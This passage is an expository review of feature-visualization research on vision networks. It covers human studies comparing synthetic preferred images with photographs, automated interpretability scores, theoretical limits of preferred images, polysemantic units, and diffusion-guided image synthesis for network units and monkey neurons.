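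Participants were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. With photographs, they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and were more often very confident in their correct answers. The researchers had included photographs only as a simple baseline, and the result surprised them.

In the second experiment, 23 people, 13 of them without expertise, judged 80 randomly chosen channels. This time the researchers varied how many reference images people saw.

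| Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nine exciting, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment: nine exciting, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment: one exciting | 64% | 73% |

People did better with photographs than with synthetic images in every arrangement, including those without weakly exciting images. They generally did better with nine images than with one, especially when the images were photographs, which supports showing several images of a unit. The score for synthetic images was ten points lower in the second experiment than in the first, even with the same arrangement. The channels and participants were different, so the often-quoted 82 percent may be too high.

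Experts did no better than other participants. Channels picked for their interpretability had at most a small advantage, so choosing attractive examples for publications seems to matter less than critics had feared.

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the new images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to understand how a network behaves on natural images. This is a good reply if we only want to know which references are more useful, but it doesn't explain whether photographs work better because they show more clearly what the unit responds to or merely because they look more like the right answer.

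The synthetic images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the search at the photographs' activation level, the images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful. With this method, recognizable patterns appeared only at much higher activations.

### Covering part of a photograph

A year later, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They reasoned that someone who knows what activates a unit should be able to predict how its activation changes when part of a photograph is hidden.

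One experiment used a photograph that excites the unit strongly and covered part of it with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square, about a sixth of its area. A program tried every position for the square. One copy of the photograph had the square where it lowered the activation most, and the other where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Because both copies show the same scene, recognizing the general kind of photograph that excites the unit is no longer enough to answer correctly.

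The main comparison involved 250 crowd workers, 50 for each of five conditions, and 18 channels of GoogLeNet. The conditions differed in the reference images:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

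All four kinds of reference image helped, but none was significantly better than another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation as accuracy with it minus accuracy without it. By this measure, the usefulness of the synthetic images was seven percentage points.

Simple rules that use no information about the unit also did better than chance. Choosing the copy in which the square covered less of the main object was correct 63 percent of the time, and so was choosing the copy in which it covered a more uniform area. This explains how people could reach 60 percent without reference images, and why comparing results with 50 percent would exaggerate the value of the images.

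Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, because the two lead researchers scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers on the same task. But the task may be too coarse. A square that covers a dog's eye usually covers much of its face, so the task cannot test whether someone knows which of the two matters. The blurred photographs point directly to the important patch, yet they gave no advantage over ordinary ones. Either people gain little from any of these images, or the task does not reliably detect when an explanation is better.

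The task can detect some improvements, since the later MACO experiment, also reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), used a version of it and found a significant benefit. But that experiment tested class units, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues tested hidden units.

### Nine networks and harder photographs

All of this evidence about hidden units came from GoogLeNet, for which Google's engineers had tuned their method. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks to test whether units are easier to understand in larger networks or in networks trained on more images. A larger network might, for example, have enough units to give each feature its own unit. Participants again chose between two whole photographs.

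The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and included two vision transformers and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Their training sets contained from about one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of these passed the quality checks.

Scale made no practical difference to how well people did. With photographs as references, their accuracy was around 80 percent for every network, and no network gave better results than GoogLeNet. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer trained on ImageNet gave worse results than GoogLeNet, although they classify images more accurately.

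Using GoogLeNet's settings for every network would have made the comparison of synthetic images unfair. Instead, for each unit, the researchers made the images as different from one another as possible, provided that they still excited the unit at least as strongly as any photograph. They left out the vision transformers because they had no satisfactory way to make synthetic images for them at the time.

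Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did for all seven remaining networks. People scored significantly better with synthetic images from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with those from the ordinary version. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' impression that such training makes preferred images clearer, though photographs still helped far more with this network.

The most discouraging result came from a small change to the task. For two networks, the researchers replaced the most extreme new photographs with ones at the 99th percentile of activation and, at the other end, with correspondingly less extreme ones. In a collection of 1.3 million photographs, about 13,000 would excite the unit more than one at the 99th percentile. Accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply.

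This might seem unfair if the photographs that excited the unit most showed one kind of thing and those that excited it somewhat less showed another. The researchers checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak with a smooth tail and no separate group at the top. A smooth distribution can still contain several kinds of image, so this check doesn't fully rule out that possibility. Either way, the reference images gave people little idea of how the unit responds outside the extremes.

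### An automated version of the task

Testing every unit in GoogLeNet, about seven thousand, would have cost around 25,000 dollars. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. The program uses DreamSim, a network tuned to human judgements of how similar two images look. For each new photograph q, it computes

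Δ(q) = average similarity to the exciting references − average similarity to the weak references.

It then estimates the probability that a person would choose correctly as

σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]),

where q⁺ is the more exciting photograph, q⁻ is the other one and σ is the sigmoid function. The average over 20 pairs of photographs is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score. The only constant fitted to human answers is α, which the researchers set using 5 percent of the units from the 2023 study.

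They give α as 0.16. If the program multiplied the difference by α, as in the formula, the probability could never exceed about 0.65. They report scores up to 0.99, so the program presumably divides by α instead. Suppose the exciting photograph has an average similarity of 0.5 to the exciting references and 0.2 to the weak ones, while the other photograph has 0.25 and 0.35. The values of Δ are then 0.3 and −0.1, and the estimated probability is σ(0.4/0.16), or 92 percent.

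The scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units. With only 30 human answers per unit, even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82. To test predictions for new units, the researchers picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from each of two networks and recruited 236 more people. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones.

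The program predicts human accuracy this well by comparing images. It has no information about the unit except which images excite it, and it does not analyze why they do. People may therefore be succeeding largely by comparing images too. If so, a unit whose exciting photographs all show birds will score highly whether it responds to feathers, beaks or branches.

The researchers used the program to examine more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human tests. GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Similarly, the average score of a ResNet-50 in training rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as its accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that networks first learn simple detectors, such as colour detectors,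 and later replace them with more complex ones.

The researchers used photographs as references because people had found them most helpful, so the ranking of 835 networks doesn't show how well synthetic images explain the networks' units. An exploratory test found no systematic advantage for sparse autoencoder features over a network's own units.

### Right answers by elimination

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in the two-choice task. If the weakly exciting references all show corn and one of the new photographs does too, a participant can choose the other photograph without knowing what excites the unit.

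To measure this effect, the researchers kept the weak references but replaced the exciting ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. People can learn almost nothing from these about what excites the unit, so accuracy should have fallen to 50 percent. It was 60.0 percent for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer.

In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and the vision transformer 80 percent. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's new baseline, which leaves about 23 points for the ResNet-50 and 27 for the transformer and reverses their order. But the ResNet-50 also had less room to improve on its baseline, and each network gained about 57 percent of the room it had. So the control casts doubt on small differences between networks, but it doesn't establish that the transformer is easier to understand.

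In the 2020 study, photographs did better than synthetic images even when people saw no weak references, so elimination cannot explain the difference. It could, however, have raised the scores for both kinds of image.

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two others. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they thought a feature was active, and in the other, they described the feature in their own words. They studied sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that excite the feature, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph it was active.

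To score a click, a program finds the heatmap's value at that point and computes p, the share of the heatmap's pixels with a value no higher than this. If m is the corresponding share for the heatmap's average value, the score is

0.5 p/m for p below m, and 0.5 + 0.5 (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

A click on a point of average value therefore scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance level. Random clicking can score lower than this, and would average about 0.35 on a heatmap with a small hot spot and m = 0.8.

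The median score was 86 out of 100 for a transformer trained on labelled images, and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose networks of the same size class. One of these four, DINOv2, learned from images without labels. It had the lowest score for clicks, but people were more confident in their descriptions of its features than of any other network's. Confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether someone has understood a feature, which also weakens the case for judging preferred images by how clear they look.

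This experiment does not show how much the synthetic images contributed, because every participant saw them together with the photographs and heatmaps. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 isolate synthetic images but mostly do not test whether they help people predict when a feature will be active. Görgün and colleagues asked people to match images to words or photographs and to describe them, and Zhou and colleagues asked raters how clearly a set of images conveyed a shared meaning. An image can score well on such tests without improving people's predictions.

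### Separating causes from what accompanies them

Defenders of synthetic images can reply that these experiments don't test the images' purpose. *Feature Visualization* uses them to separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies those causes. It also recommends looking at them together with photographs.

The original two-choice task cannot show which images better reveal what causes a unit to respond, because a person who mistakes a feather detector for a beak detector scores almost as well as someone who identifies it correctly. The 2020 and 2023 studies therefore show only that photographs are better for predicting which ordinary photographs excite a unit.

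The occlusion task is a more direct test, since participants have to decide which part of a scene matters. If synthetic images isolated the cause in a way that people could use, participants should have done better with them than with photographs, but they did equally well with both. The mixed condition tested the advice to combine the two kinds of image, which brought no measurable gain. These results are evidence against the defenders' claim as it applies to the 2017 method and GoogLeNet, but the evidence is limited because the study covered only 18 channels and the large square often hid both the cause and whatever appeared with it.

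Combining synthetic images with photographs might still help a researcher who has time to examine one unit closely, because a synthetic image can suggest a hypothesis that the researcher can then test with more photographs. The crowd workers could not do this because they saw a fixed set of images and chose between two answers, typically within ten seconds.

A better test would use photographs that separate the suspected cause from what usually appears with it, such as a pile of loose feathers and a bird whose feathers are covered. None of these experiments deliberately chose such photographs. The closest precedent is the photograph from which Nguyen and colleagues erased the bird to test a captioning network.

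## Whether a preferred image shows how a unit treats ordinary photographs

When people cannot predict a unit's activation from its preferred image, they may have misread the image, or the image may lack the information they need. One can examine the second possibility without any participants, by setting out the inference that a viewer makes:

1. This image excites the unit more than any other image does.
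2. What excites a unit most shows what the unit encodes.
3. Therefore the unit encodes what this image shows.

The first premise is rarely quite true, since the search may stop at a local peak and the prior may exclude better images. Even if we grant it, the second premise needs support. An image that shows what the unit encodes should help a viewer predict s(x) for a new photograph x. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues more cautiously hoped for "a good first-order representation" of what a unit does.

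### Linear units

The second premise holds for a linear unit, whose preferred image x⁺ of length ρ is its own weights rescaled. If M is the activation at x⁺ and m is the activation at −x⁺, the lowest for that length, then for every other image

s(x) = (M + m)/2 + ((M − m)/2)(x⁺·x)/ρ².

For the two-pixel unit with weights (3, 4) and preferred image (0.6, 0.8), M is 5 and m is −5. The formula gives the image (2, 1) an activation of 5 × 2 = 10, which matches the direct calculation from the weights, 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. The preferred image, M and m therefore describe the unit completely.

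This depends on fixing the length. If the search instead keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, it sets pixels with positive weights to 1 and pixels with negative weights to 0, so the image records only the sign of each weight. For example, the units

0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1 and 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9

both reach their highest activation, 1, at (1, 0) and their lowest, 0, at (0, 1). For the image (1, 1), the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

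### Two units with the same peak

For nonlinear units, the premise can fail even with a single variable. Two example units, adapted from a proof in *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023), respond to the contrast x of a striped pattern, which ranges from 0 to 1. The first outputs 0 up to a contrast of ½ and 2x − 1 above it. The second outputs 2x up to ½ and then stays at 1.

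| Contrast | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second unit | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Full-contrast stripes are a preferred image for both units, and a blank image is a least preferred one. Tilting the flat stretches slightly would make these two images the only extremes and hardly change the other values. If all photographs have contrasts between 0.1 and 0.9, the two units respond differently to every photograph.

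In this example, the preferred image correctly shows that stripes matter. With more variables, it can fail to show which features matter in ordinary photographs. Suppose one unit gives 10 for a pattern that appears in no photograph and 1 for wheels, while another gives 10 for the same pattern and 1 for leaves, and both give 0 for everything else. Both units would have the same preferred image, which shows neither wheels nor leaves.

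Preferred images often excite units far more than photographs do. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), an image synthesized for a network that predicts brain activity drove the network's simulated face area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. According to the paper, this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

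### What the theorems assume

In a 2024 ICML paper, Geirhos and colleagues generalize the one-variable example. They assume the viewer has the exact images with the highest and lowest activations and knows both activations, which is more than a real search provides. Pixel values and activations lie between 0 and 1. The viewer can use any rule to predict the unit's activations for other images from this information.

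One such rule always predicts the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation. Its error is never more than half the range, and it doesn't use what the images show. The theorems concern whether knowing something about the function in advance allows a better guarantee.

| What the viewer knows about the function | Error that no rule can exclude | Can the viewer always tell whether an activation is nearer the highest or the lowest? |
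|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Half the range | No |
| It is a neural network | Half the range | No |
| It is a neural network that minimizes the expected loss for some distribution of data | Half the range | No |
| It is linear, plus a constant, on each piece of the image space | Half the range | No |
| It is monotonic: raising pixel values never lowers it, or never raises it | Half the range | No |
| It is convex: between two images, it never exceeds the straight line joining their values | A quarter of the range | No |
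| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | Half the range, if L is at least twice the average slope between the two extreme images | No, under the same condition |
| It is linear plus a constant, with two pixels | Half the range, if the extreme images are (1, 0) and (0, 1) | No, under the same condition |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one pixel | None | Yes |
| It is constant | None | Yes |

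The proofs use pairs of units like the two striped-pattern units. Any rule receives the same information about both, so it makes the same prediction for both. At a contrast of ½, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 1, so the prediction is off by at least ½ for one of them. Both units are monotonic and piecewise linear, and a large enough network can compute either. Requiring convexity rules out the second unit but still allows the first unit and a straight line, which differ by at most ½, so the unavoidable error falls from ½ to ¼.

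Knowing a tighter limit on the slope would help. Both units have a slope of 2 somewhere. If the viewer knew that the slope never exceeds 1, only a straight line could rise from 0 to 1 over that distance, so the extremes would determine the whole function. Geirhos and colleagues also note that adding a regularizer to the search can make linear units predictable again. For example, with a penalty on squared length, the preferred image again shows the size of each weight as well as its sign.

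These are worst-case results. For every non-constant function in the "no" rows, there is another function with the same extremes for which the viewer's rule fails, but the theorems don't show how often training produces such a function. The proof for the row about minimizing a loss allows made-up data and uses inputs spread evenly over all possible images, so networks trained on photographs may be a much narrower class. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions, which training could easily learn. The theorems also measure the largest error over all images, including static, whereas a researcher may be content with a small average error on photographs.

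People did better than chance in the prediction experiments. According to Geirhos and colleagues, this is consistent with the theorems, because a person's way of reading the images may happen to suit the units in the experiment. But there is no known way to tell in advance whether it will suit a new unit.

If the theory is a good guide to practice, people should more easily understand units that behave more linearly. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units for which they had human scores. They started searches from photographs that strongly excited each unit and measured how far the gradient turned from one step to the next. People had tended to do better with units whose gradient turned less in the first steps (a rank correlation of −0.36). The correlation weakened over the full 512 steps, and a second measure, how far the search strayed from a straight line, showed no relation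 to the human scores. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its preferred images mislead. Their experiment on an unaltered GoogLeNet matters more for ordinary use. If an image synthesized for the "cat" unit shows how the network recognizes cats, it should excite many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats.

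They chose class units because everyone knows what these should respond to. They picked ten classes at random, made ten images for each with Google's 2017 method and left out photographs that the network misclassified. For a pair of images, they computed the rank correlation between the two lists of activations in a layer. It is high if the activations that are large for one image are also large for the other. They then rescaled the average correlation r between synthetic images and photographs of the same class:

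similarity = (r − r_different) / (r_same − r_different),

where r_same is the average for two photographs of the same class and r_different is the average for two photographs of different classes. A similarity of 1 means that the synthetic cat resembles a photographed cat as closely as another photographed cat does. A similarity of 0 means that it resembles it no more than a photographed aeroplane does.

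The similarity stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues would accept a difference in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures. But they expected the middle layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects, to react to a synthetic cat much as they do to a real one.

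To test whether any unfamiliar image would fail this check, the researchers recomputed both baselines with two other collections of photographs, one of which, NINCO, contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other far more than synthetic images resembled photographs. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore does not explain the result, although synthetic images may be much more unfamiliar than anything in NINCO.

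The check compares activations position by position (one layer has 802,816 activations), so even an image with the right features gets a low score if they are in unusual places. Synthetic images are also, arguably, supposed to leave out whatever merely accompanies the cause, such as the sofa under the cat. Both effects would lower the similarity, but it is hard to see why they would lower it to that of an aeroplane if the image shows a recognizable part of a cat.

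Passing the check proves little, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. If a unit responds only to grass and its image shows realistic cows on grass, the image passes but wrongly suggests that the unit responds to cows. The check favors images that resemble photographs, and a strong prior can produce that resemblance.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the check, confirmed that ordinary preferred images do badly, and proposed a remedy. The search starts from a photograph x₀ and minimizes

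E(x) = −s(x) + λ|Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)|,

where Φ lists the activations in an early layer. The program averages this over 16 random crops, applying the same crop to both images. For a suitable λ, the resulting images resembled photographs of the class even more closely than the photographs resembled one another. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the images begin as photographs and the penalty holds their early activations in place.

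The method can also add features that the unit did not detect in the original image. In the paper's example, maximizing the "school bus" unit adds parts of a bus to an iguana. The paper therefore recommends masking regions that did not contribute to the original activation. In a small test, participants predicted which of two similar photographs would excite a unit. They were right 50.3 percent of the time without help, 55.9 percent with strongly activating photographs and 58.4 percent with accentuated images. The paper reports a significant advantage for its images, but each figure has a standard error of about 5 points.

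### Activations below the peak

A preferred image could accurately show what activates a unit most strongly and still show little about what the unit does, because most photographs excite it only moderately. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much these moderate activations matter. They set one channel at a time to zero in an otherwise unaltered ResNet-50 and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 photographs. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the photographs that excited the channel most.

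| Photographs that excite the channel most | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.258% |
| Top 100 | 1.522% |
| Top tenth | 31.42% |
| Top half | 77.46% |

A photograph among the 15 that activate the channel most strongly has about nine times the average effect, but there are too few such photographs to account for much of what the channel does. The top tenth accounts for 39 percent of the effect in the last block of layers and 12 percent in the first layer, so a preferred image is least representative early in the network.

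Moderate activations can also correspond to different content from high ones. Unit 136 in the last block activates strongly for snow and skiing and less strongly for dog-like animals. An accurate image of its peak would show snow or skis but not the animals.

A preferred image also doesn't show what lowers a unit's activation. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, cites evidence that many such neurons have both features that excite them and features that suppress them. The researchers therefore also look for the photographs that activate a neuron least.

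### Units that respond to unrelated things

Unit 136 is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things that seem unrelated to people. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows another such unit, which responds to both doughnuts and carrots. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network uses more features than it has units by spreading them over shared units. This causes little confusion as long as the features that share a unit rarely appear together.

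A single preferred image can hide the fact that a unit responds to two objects separately. Let d be the amount of dog in an image and v the amount of violin, with d² + v² = 1. If the unit computes 5d + 4v, the image that maximizes its activation is a mixture, with d = 0.78, v = 0.62 and an activation of 6.4. A viewer may conclude that the unit responds only when both are present, although a violin alone gives an activation of 4. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) notes that preferred images often mix unrelated objects.

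If the unit instead computes whichever is larger, 5d or 4v, the best image is pure dog. Searches from other starting points can end at pure violin, but that image produces an activation of only 4, so a researcher who keeps the strongest result never sees it. Showing several images helps here, but it helps less with a unit like 136, whose second meaning appears at activations too low for a search for high values to settle on.

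Dogs and violins might share some property that the network uses but people have no word for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* allows for this by defining concepts so that they need no natural human description. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, offer evidence on the question from DINOv2, without retraining its weights. For each image region that strongly excites a unit, they multiply every activation in the layer below by its weight to get each lower unit's exact contribution. They then group regions with similar contributions.

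Suppose a unit has weights (2, 2, 1). A dog produces the activations (3, 0, 1) in the layer below, and a violin produces (0, 3, 1). The contributions are (6, 0, 1) and (0, 6, 1), so the unit outputs 7 for both images, but mostly from different inputs. The program splits the unit into two subunits with weights (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 2, 0.5). For the dog, the subunits output 6.5 and 0.5, which still add up to 7.

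In one real unit, the separate groups showed dogs, violins and oceans. If the unit were responding to a hidden property they share, we would expect the same lower units to contribute each time. Different contributions don't prove that the unit has several meanings, though, because a network might also detect one thing in two ways, such as a car seen from the front and from the side. The subunits averaged 64.9 on a score for how coherent a unit's top images are, compared with 36.2 for the original units. Each subunit is an ordinary weighted sum, so a researcher can synthesize a preferred image for each meaning separately.

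The problem seems to persist in larger networks. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*) looked for units that respond alike in independently trained networks, including vision networks of up to 5 billion parameters. The number of these shared units grew as a power of the total number of units, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared ones, so their proportion falls by about 60 percent. The shared units became more selective as networks grew, while the other units, which made up an increasing share of the total, stayed less selective. A preferred image may therefore summarize some units in a large network well but most of them poorly.

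### The image as a hypothesis

The argument still gives a useful result if we weaken its second premise. If an image strongly excites a unit, something in the image is enough to excite it in that setting. The image suggests hypotheses about what that something is and whether it also matters in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using preferred images to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it.

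One test uses photographs from the unit's whole range of activations to check whether the suspected feature raises the activation and whether anything else strongly excites the unit. The photographs with the highest activations are not enough, because two units can share those as well as a preferred image and still respond differently to the rest.

Another test changes the photograph. *LINE* (2026), which labels units automatically, uses an image generator to remove only the labelled object. Removing a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another reduced the activations of the corresponding ResNet-50 units to nearly zero. These are selected examples, and a generator may alter more than the object. A polysemantic unit would also pass this test. Removing the dog from every dog photograph would deactivate the dog-and-violin unit each time, but only the first test would reveal that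 the unit also responds to violins.

A researcher can also intervene on the network. Bağcı and colleagues used a model that writes captions for photographs, found the subunits that most supported the answer "yes" to a question such as "Is there a cake in the image?", and pushed their activations far below zero. The cake disappeared from the caption, and most of the other objects stayed. Suppressing whole units instead removed more of the other objects for the same success rate in removing the target, as one would expect if those units also encoded other things.

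## Diffusion models as the prior: sampling images for features, 2023 to 2026

A unit's preferred image suggests better hypotheses about what the unit encodes if it resembles the photographs the network normally processes, and several varied images can suggest more than one hypothesis. Plug and Play Generative Networks was designed for both realism and variety, but its denoiser was a weak model of photographs and it added too little noise to draw true samples. From 2023, researchers replaced the denoiser with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise at many levels.

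### Denoising with an added gradient

To train a diffusion model, a program takes a photograph x₀ and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε.

The number ᾱ_t is close to 1 at the first noise levels, where the photograph is almost clean, and close to 0 at the last, where almost nothing but noise is left. A network receives x_t and t and learns to predict the noise. If its prediction is ε̂, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the clean image:

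x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε̂) / √ᾱ_t.

For example, if ᾱ_t is 0.36, a noisy pixel is 1.3 and the predicted noise is 0.5, the estimate for that pixel is (1.3 − 0.8 × 0.5)/0.6 = 1.5.

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise. At each step it removes a small part of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise. It doesn't jump straight to x̂₀, because under heavy noise x̂₀ is a blurry average of all the photographs consistent with the noisy image. Because the starting noise and the fresh noise are random, each run produces a different image.

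The predicted noise also gives the gradient of the log density of noisy images, which is approximately −ε̂/√(1 − ᾱ_t). This is the same relation between denoising and the prior that Nguyen and colleagues used, but now it is available at every noise level. A researcher can therefore steer the process by adding the gradient of a second energy term:

ε̂ ← ε̂ + λ ∂E(x̂₀)/∂x_t, with E = −s.

Each step subtracts ε̂, so the image moves towards higher activation. The unit receives the estimate x̂₀ instead of the noisy image x_t because most networks have never been trained on noisy images, and their responses to them would mean little. Backpropagation runs from the unit to x̂₀ and then through the diffusion model to x_t, and neither network needs retraining.

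### Images for monkey neurons

*Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area of the macaque brain. It used two types of network, both trained to predict how strongly each of 1,244 recorded neurons fires for a given image. The first type reused the early layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and predicted each neuron's response from a fixed position in the image. The second type learned everything from the neural recordings and could shift that position depending on the image, and its predictions were 12 percent better.

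For 90 neurons that both types of network predicted well, the researchers compared guided diffusion with gradient ascent on pixels, in which they blurred the gradient. They made each image with one group of five networks, then measured the predicted response in a separately trained group of either the same type or the other type.

| Images made with | Tested on | Gradient ascent | Guided diffusion |
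|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-position networks | Same type | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Fixed-position networks | Other type | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Shifting-position networks | Same type | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Shifting-position networks | Other type | 4.42 | 5.50 |

Guided diffusion did significantly better in every row except the first, and it took 46 seconds per image compared with 219. But the shifting-position networks responded with 10.56 to images made for their own type and only 6.53 to images made for the other type, although both types predict the same neurons. So even with a prior learned from photographs, much of an image's effect depended on the particular model. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues expected their images to drive real neurons at least as well as the older ones, but they tested this only on networks.

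The multiplier λ controls how much the unit matters relative to the prior. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased the predicted responses, while low values gave more natural-looking scenes. The program rescaled the activation gradient to length 1 at every step, so the gradient's original size had no effect, and the researchers kept the best of three images for each neuron. The images are therefore not samples from a distribution of the form p(x) exp(βs(x)).

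Some neuroscientists prefer to avoid such a prior. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes an unconstrained search for images that a network predicts will excite small regions of human visual cortex. The stated reason is that natural-looking images "may not be truly faithful to the model".

### Searching for a prompt

Many diffusion models also accept a written prompt, which a text encoder turns into a list of vectors. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, search for vectors instead of pixels. If G(z, t) is the image that the model draws from starting noise z and prompt t, they look for

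t* = arg max, over t, of the average over z of s(G(z, t)).

The program draws new noise z at each optimization step, since a prompt tuned to a single z would work only for that z. To save time, it uses a fast diffusion model that needs fewer than ten denoising steps. It has no added regularizer because the diffusion model already acts as one, as the generator did in DGN-AM.

Part of the prompt can be ordinary text. Starting it with "the shape of", for example, directs the search towards shapes. The other vectors can take any values, including ones that match no word. After the search, each new z produces another image. These images vary because the model can draw one prompt in many ways. The search maximizes only their average activation, so it will favor a prompt that always gives nearly the same picture if that prompt's average is slightly higher.

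In one result, the images for the "padlock" class of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 showed a wooden surface and no padlock. If the image model can draw padlocks, their absence suggests that wood alone is enough to excite the class unit. Pennisi and colleagues automated the search for such cases. For each class, they took the five features that matter most to it from the layer before the output and synthesized ten images for each feature. A segmentation program then measured how much of each image showed the class object. A low average marked the feature as spurious, meaning it accompanies the object without being part of it.

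In this automated version, the search also maximizes the probability of the class, because the same feature may serve several classes. The images then show what excites the feature and the class together, which may differ from what excites the feature alone.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) requires the prompt to consist of real words. It gives a sentence with blanks to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and adjusts a set of free vectors placed in front of the sentence to change which words BERT fills in. Selecting a word is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so the method uses Gumbel-softmax, which picks a single word at random according to BERT's scores but passes back a gradient as if the choice had been gradual.

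The gradient reaching the free vectors is often too weak to be useful, so the method stores the word with the best average result so far for each blank and trains the vectors to make BERT predict it. A vision-language model then describes the finished images and writes a report on the class.

In one study, 100 participants compared both methods' images with heatmaps showing which parts of photographs matter to a feature. They more often found DEXTER's images similar in meaning or context, and DiffExplainer's similar in shape, texture or colour. One would expect this if words are good at naming objects and free vectors are better at specifying textures. Words are least suited to the features of middle layers, such as a curve at a particular angle, because people have no names for them.

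### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Zhou and colleagues visualized features of this less nameable kind in DINOv3, a network that learns from images without labels. They took the features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations a in three steps:

h = W_E a + b_E,

z = h with all but the k largest entries set to zero,

â = W_D z + b_D.

W_E and W_D are tables of weights, and b_E and b_D are constants. Training makes the reconstruction â as close as possible to a. Each column of W_D is a dictionary entry, a direction in activation space that represents one feature, and the matching component of z is that feature's strength. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has units.

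A layer of two units can represent three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An image with only the second feature, at strength 2, produces the activations (−1, 1.73). The third feature at the same strength would also give the first unit an activation of −1, so that unit alone can't identify which feature is present. If the encoder takes the dot product of the activations with each direction, h is (−1, 2, −1). Keeping only the largest entry recovers the second feature at its correct strength.

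Zhou and colleagues trained a variant that also uses neighbouring positions to compute h. They used a million ImageNet photographs and kept 64 features active at each of 256 positions. To get one number s(x) for a whole image, they added 0.3 times the feature's highest activation at any position to 0.7 times its average. Using the maximum alone had been less stable.

They also checked whether features are easier to interpret than units. The language model GPT-5.4 rated the clarity of sets of four synthesized images for 100 random units and 100 random features. The units averaged 2.24 and the features 2.90 on a scale from 1 to 4. The 2024 comparison by Zimmermann and colleagues had found no systematic advantage for such features, using photographs and estimates of human accuracy. A language model's impression of clarity is weaker evidence than those estimates, but the two studies also examined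 different networks.

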